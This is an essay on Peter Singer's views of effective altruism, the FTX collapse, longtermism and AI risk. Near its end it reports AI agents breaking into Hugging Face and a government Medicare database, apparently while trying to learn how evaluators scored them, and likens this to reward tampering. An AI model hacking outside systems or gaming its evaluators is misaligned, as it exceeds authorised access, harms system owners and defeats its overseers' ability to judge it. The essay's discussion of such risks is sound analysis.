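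If our Earth is worth 1, a single round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, so playing is 2% better than not playing. The same is true of every later round, however many Earths the player has won. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the chance of winning all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and unless the player does so and ends up with 1,024 happy Earths, nobody is left alive. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually, after about two rounds on average, even though each decision to continue raises the expected value.

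Cowen took this to show that we need some loyalty to the Earth we have, and so cannot be fully impartial. Singer replied that the problem is just as serious for someone who is completely impartial. He seems to be right, since a person could care equally about everyone on both Earths and still refuse to risk all of them.

Singer first answered that the example shows more about gambling than about utilitarianism. In the real world, he said, we cannot keep doubling the amount of well-being, so we should not play double or nothing. He admitted that Cowen's hypothetical might avoid this objection, since it assumes that another Earth can always be created. A limit on doubling would also rule out only the later rounds. The first round alone raises expected value by 2% but has a 49% chance of killing everyone, and most people would refuse that too. Singer called the gamble a paradox and "somewhat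 baffling", and said he was not claiming to solve it.

Singer did not need to solve the puzzle posed by Cowen's game to criticise Bankman-Fried, who, as Singer put it, ended up with "nothing or worse than nothing". A player who loses Cowen's game is left with zero, but FTX's collapse also hurt customers and damaged the movement, so the total loss exceeded the original stake. If losing does additional harm equal to even 5% of the stake, the expected value of a round falls to 1.02 − 0.49 × 0.05, or about 0.996 times the stake, and a risk-neutral player should turn it down.

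### What the collapse says about the movement

Singer has continued to defend effective altruism. The Guardian reported in 2023 that he did not believe FTX discredited it in any way. After Bankman-Fried's arrest, he told Big Think, in *Alive and well*, that the movement was "much bigger than Sam Bankman-Fried, or any one person, no matter how wealthy". In Capital Brief's *Effective Altruism pioneer Peter Singer says 'incompetent' SBF hasn't tarnished movement*, he also rejected the claim that Bankman-Fried had corrupted the movement. Singer's remarks to Cowen about basic rules are a better guide to his view than the word "incompetent". It is an odd word for someone who stole from his customers, and on its own it would suggest that Singer objects mainly to fraud that fails.

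Effective altruism had come to rely heavily on Bankman-Fried's money. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was giving away about $200 million a year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022). The Future Fund had planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps $1 billion. When FTX failed, MacAskill and the others who ran the fund resigned, writing that they could no longer process grants. Organisations that had hired staff because they were promised grants were in trouble, whether they worked on pandemics or AI. The collapse also left the movement more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, whose money is honestly earned but comes largely from one company's shares.

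The FTX collapse is not evidence for or against giving priority to AI risk. If Bankman-Fried had spent his customers' deposits on malaria nets, the fraud would have been just as wrong, and the nets would still have prevented malaria. Likewise, a useful AI safety grant is still useful if the money came from fraud.

Cowen's gamble is more relevant to AI, because the argument from 10¹⁶ future lives also relies on expected value. A donor who refuses the gamble despite its expected gain of 2% has accepted that expected value is not always a good guide. That donor has some reason to be wary of ranking a tiny chance of saving a vast future above saving people now. But the donor could still fund AI safety for the sake of people alive today, if the money would reduce their risk enough.

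## Singer's view of longtermism and AI risk

Singer agrees with longtermists more than his criticisms of them suggest. In 2023 he told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that "all moments of existence of sentient beings are equally important". He also thinks human extinction would be a great loss. Tyler Cowen asked him on *Conversations with Tyler* that year whether extinction would be less of a tragedy if the universe contained many intelligent aliens whom we could never meet. Singer said the loss would be the same, because the same amount of happiness would disappear, even if it was a smaller share of the total.

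The size of that loss depends on whether it matters that good lives never begin, which Singer is unsure about. He is sympathetic to the total view, which counts every additional happy life as a gain, partly because he has no better alternative. But he told Wiblin and colleagues in December 2019 that uncertainty is no reason to ignore future lives. If someone gives the total view only a 1% chance of being right, and there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, 1% of them is still 100 trillion, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive now. Singer did not use these figures, but he reasoned in the same way and said he accepted the argument.

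Singer also feels no special loyalty to the human species. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought the question to ask was whose side you are on. Singer told Cowen that if the aliens' calculations were right, he would be on their side. When Walker described a similar case, in which artificial beings cause our extinction but live far better lives than any human, Singer answered that we should wish them luck. He had already written in *The logic of effective altruism* (Singer, 2015) that the risk from AI depends less on whether it is friendly to us than on whether it is friendly to the wellbeing of all sentient beings.

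Singer's view of AI replacing humans therefore depends on whether the machines would be happy. He would count all our future happiness as lost if they felt nothing, but he might consider the change an improvement if they were blissful. Someone who funds AI safety to keep humans alive and in control would presumably call both outcomes a catastrophe. Singer agreed with Cowen that the language models of 2023 were not sentient.

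### Whether anyone knows what to do

In a 2015 interview about *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer said he could understand how to reduce the risk from asteroids by finding the ones on a collision course and working out how to deflect them. He found it very hard to see what anyone could do at that stage about a takeover by AI. He later put this more strongly. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019) quotes him as saying that we do not know enough "to divert any funds from the existing charities".

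The article replies that people learn how to prevent a danger by studying it, so not knowing how is a reason to fund research. One of its examples is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior. Singer accepts this reasoning for asteroids, since he told Wiblin that we should develop the technology to deflect one.

AI safety methods are harder to test than asteroid deflectors. Engineers can test a deflector on a harmless asteroid and use physics to predict how it would work on a dangerous one. A safety method that works on today's AI may fail on a system clever enough to get around it, so researchers could work for years without knowing whether they had reduced the risk. This uncertainty is a reason for caution about how much to spend, but it hardly justifies spending nothing. By the end of 2019 Singer seemed to agree. He told Wiblin that it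 was "perfectly reasonable" for machine learning researchers who expected powerful AI soon to work on its dangers, but he described this as a relatively modest investment.

### Fifty to a hundred years

Singer also thought there was plenty of time. In 2018 he told the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, in *Philosopher Peter Singer on AI, Transhumanism and Ethics*, that AI smart enough to take over was perhaps 50 to 100 years away. He thought climate change, poverty and population growth were far more immediate.

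The Oxford Political Review article presents this as odd for someone who gives no moral weight to distance in time. But the reason Singer gave Wiblin is consistent with that principle. He said that in 20 or 30 years we would know more about how such AI might come about and how to align its values with ours. On this view, a distant danger matters just as much as a near one, but money spent on it later will do more good.

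But waiting is safe only if the forecast is right, and experts disagreed widely. In one survey cited in the article, 352 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so within seven years. By their estimate, putting off safety work for 20 years meant at least a 10% chance of starting too late. Wiblin wanted some people to start immediately as insurance, and Singer replied that he was in no position to say the shorter forecasts were wrong.

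Singer said that if the chance of an existential catastrophe were 1%, reducing it would "definitely be worth doing". In response, the article cites a survey by Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 18%. Singer had warned in 2016 against taking these estimates too seriously, because only 31% of the people surveyed had responded and AI researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the importance of their field. Both points are fair, but they do not bring the estimate below 1%. If everyone who ignored the survey had answered zero, the average would still have been about 5.6%, and the researchers would have had to exaggerate more than fivefold for the true figure to be under 1%. Singer could still argue that a 1% risk justifies spending only if the money reduces it.

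Singer expected to have 20 or 30 years to learn more, an estimate that now looks much too long. On the podcast Singer hosts with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, William MacAskill said AI would more likely than not bring enormous changes, even within the next five or ten years. He also thought it more likely than not that AI scientists would eventually replace human ones entirely. If MacAskill is right about the timing, what we learn over 20 or 30 years will come too late to be much use.

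### A narrow movement

Singer also objected on strategic grounds. He told the Oxford Political Review that too many resources were going into "rather speculative long-termism", and that a movement preoccupied with AI taking over would be very narrow. He told Wiblin and colleagues that most charitable giving does not come from billionaires, and that far more ordinary donors will respond to poverty or animal suffering than to the risk of extinction. He thought work on extinction risk should continue, but did not want it to become the movement's public face.

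Wiblin replied that the best size for a movement depends on what it is trying to do. A malaria charity can use $50 from anyone, whereas reducing the risk of extinction may depend on a few people with technical skill or influence over policy. He wondered whether longtermists should use a different name. Singer thought this might help, but argued that longtermists also benefit from a broad movement. He had seen people join the animal movement because they cared about cats and dogs, learn that far more farm animals suffer, and end up working to help farm animals instead. Similarly, people who come to effective altruism because of poverty may stay to hear the arguments about the long-term future.

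This is sensible advice about recruitment, though critics could call it bait-and-switch. It has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, because an important cause can still attract few people.

### The Hinge of History

In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) raises a more serious worry. He begins with Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that our descendants, possibly digital minds, could start to populate the galaxy this century and live there for tens of billions of years. We have found no sign of other intelligent life, so we may be alone in the galaxy, and our choices may determine whether conscious beings ever fill it. Singer grants that this could be true.

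But Singer warns that when so much is at stake, every other problem can look tiny and almost any means of ensuring survival can look justified. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis thought a thousand-year Reich was reason enough to exterminate people. Singer says he is not suggesting that today's longtermists would accept atrocities, but he adds that Marx did not expect a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people either.

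Several people objected when a member reposted the article on the movement's forum. One pointed out that somebody could have said the same to the young Singer, since the suffering of billions of farm animals might also seem to excuse violence. He would hardly have abandoned their cause for that reason. Another argued that people should present a dangerous but true idea carefully rather than reject it. These are good replies to anyone who thinks the comparison refutes longtermism, but Singer's conclusion was about which means to choose.

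A third commenter observed that some moral theories forbid atrocities on principle, while utilitarians can reject them only because of their likely consequences. This is awkward for Singer, who told Wiblin and colleagues that he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if he were confident that this would stop a nuclear bomb and save millions of people. If millions of lives could justify that, 10¹⁶ lives could presumably justify much worse. Singer's main defense is his advice after the FTX collapse to follow basic rules when you might be wrong about the results.

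Singer recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now. He writes that enabling people to escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to help as almost anything else, and will have done good even if this is not a critical time. The member who reposted the article thought fighting poverty was extremely unlikely to reduce existential risk as much as AI safety research does.

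Education seems a slow way to prevent an AI disaster. A girl who started school at six in 2021 will be 16 in 2031, by which time MacAskill forecasts that AI may have transformed the world. She will have benefited from school whatever happens with AI, though AI safety work can also help people alive today.

### Too much emphasis on AI

By 2023 Singer was saying directly that effective altruists gave AI risk more attention than was justified, though he told Cowen that he was not an expert on it. He suspected that this was partly because people in AI enjoy such problems. He said that working out how to align a superintelligent system with human values is in some ways more interesting than working out how to reduce the suffering of factory-farmed animals.

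That may explain how a movement could overrate a problem, but it is not evidence that the movement has done so. Some people presumably study malaria because they find parasites fascinating, which does not make the disease less deadly.

Singer also worried that encouraging people to ignore present suffering could make them callous, which might make the future worse too. If this happened, it would count against longtermism even by its own standards. But he offered no evidence for it, and Coefficient Giving's sharp increase in global health funding in 2026 is evidence against it.

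Singer gave Walker a different reason, that the far future is too uncertain. MacAskill has talked about the next billion years, but Singer found it "pretty inconceivable" that anyone could make a difference so far ahead, except by making sure that humans are still around. That exception is a large one, because a person who prevents extinction in 2030 needs to predict nothing about the next billion years except that there will be people to live in them. Singer also told Walker that superintelligence would probably come this century, so work on it hardly counts as very long-term.

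Walker suggested that slowing AI down could be dangerous, since humanity might then lack a technology that would have saved it from an asteroid. Singer agreed that it is hard to know what we might later regret not doing. This uncertainty is a harder problem for AI safety than how far away the future is, because a well-intentioned grant could increase the risk. The asteroid example is less worrying than it sounds, though, because a ten-year delay would matter only if the asteroid arrived before the delayed technology was ready.

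Singer sounded less sure of his criticism in an interview on Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, recorded after Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025. He said he had "mixed feelings" about efforts to stop AI from causing extinction. He still thought them much more speculative than fighting poverty or factory farming, and he took bioterrorism and nuclear war much more seriously as risks that people could reduce. But he said that if there was a chance of quintillions of happy beings in the future, it would be tragic to lose them, and that it was "not obvious that they're wrong" to give preventing extinction a high priority.

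In the published extracts from his conversation with MacAskill, Singer mostly asks questions and offers no opinion about AI. He asks how MacAskill balances present problems against future ones. MacAskill replies that we should work on the problems we have now, but this does not make the future ones go away. At the time, MacAskill worried most that a few people could gain unprecedented power once AI can generally do human work.

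### The attack of 2026

The Trump administration accused effective altruism of spreading AI "doom" but also attacked it on other grounds, which led Singer to defend the movement's work on AI more openly. The US Department of War posted on X that it was focused on "Americanism, not effective altruism", and an internal White House memo contained the accusation that the movement was "putting shrimp over families". Singer responded in his newsletter on 20 October 2026. The post is written in the first person as Singer, though its metadata list Suzi Jamil as the author.

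The shrimp presumably refer to the movement's interest in shrimp welfare. In 2023, Walker asked Singer whether we should ever spend money on creating trillions of blissful shrimp instead of on human welfare. Singer did not know how anyone could tell whether shrimp feel bliss, but said that if we had reason to believe they could, it would be a good thing to do. The memo therefore caricatures an idea he is willing to defend in principle. In practice, he points to the lives GiveWell's top charities save, and contrasts them with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths.

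Singer writes that the movement "has been right for some time" about AI, because it warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what we want. As evidence, he cites break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Australian government's Medicare database, and Anthropic's agents have also broken into outside systems. The Hugging Face case fits the early warnings well, because the independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluators were scoring them. That is close to Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its reward sensor.

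Singer's account of the danger is less precise. He says "misaligned" refers to AI's propensity to want to destroy humanity, but researchers usually use the word for any system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have been misaligned in this sense without wishing anyone harm. The Oxford Political Review article had already argued in 2019 that when Singer spoke of "malevolence" and "hostility", he was not engaging with some of the main arguments for AI safety.

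Singer seems to trust the experts more than he did. In 2016 he discounted AI researchers' estimates because the researchers had a reason to exaggerate, but in 2026 he cites warnings from the people designing the technology that it could wipe out our species. He does not explain the change, though the break-ins are an obvious possible reason. He mentions that more than two thirds of Americans are concerned about how fast AI is developing. Citing public concern is a reasonable reply to a government that calls the movement un-American, but it is not evidence about the risk itself.

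Singer also writes, "I am not an AI doomer." He believes AI can go well, and mentions its use in drug discovery and education. He does not rank AI above poverty or withdraw his comment to Cowen that the movement puts too much emphasis on AI. These views are consistent, because people can spend too much on addressing a real danger.

Predicting the break-ins also does not show that anyone knew how to prevent them. They happened about ten years after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority. The research it funded may have achieved little, or the incidents might have been worse without that research. Singer's 2015 doubt about what anyone could do to reduce the risk is compatible with either explanation.
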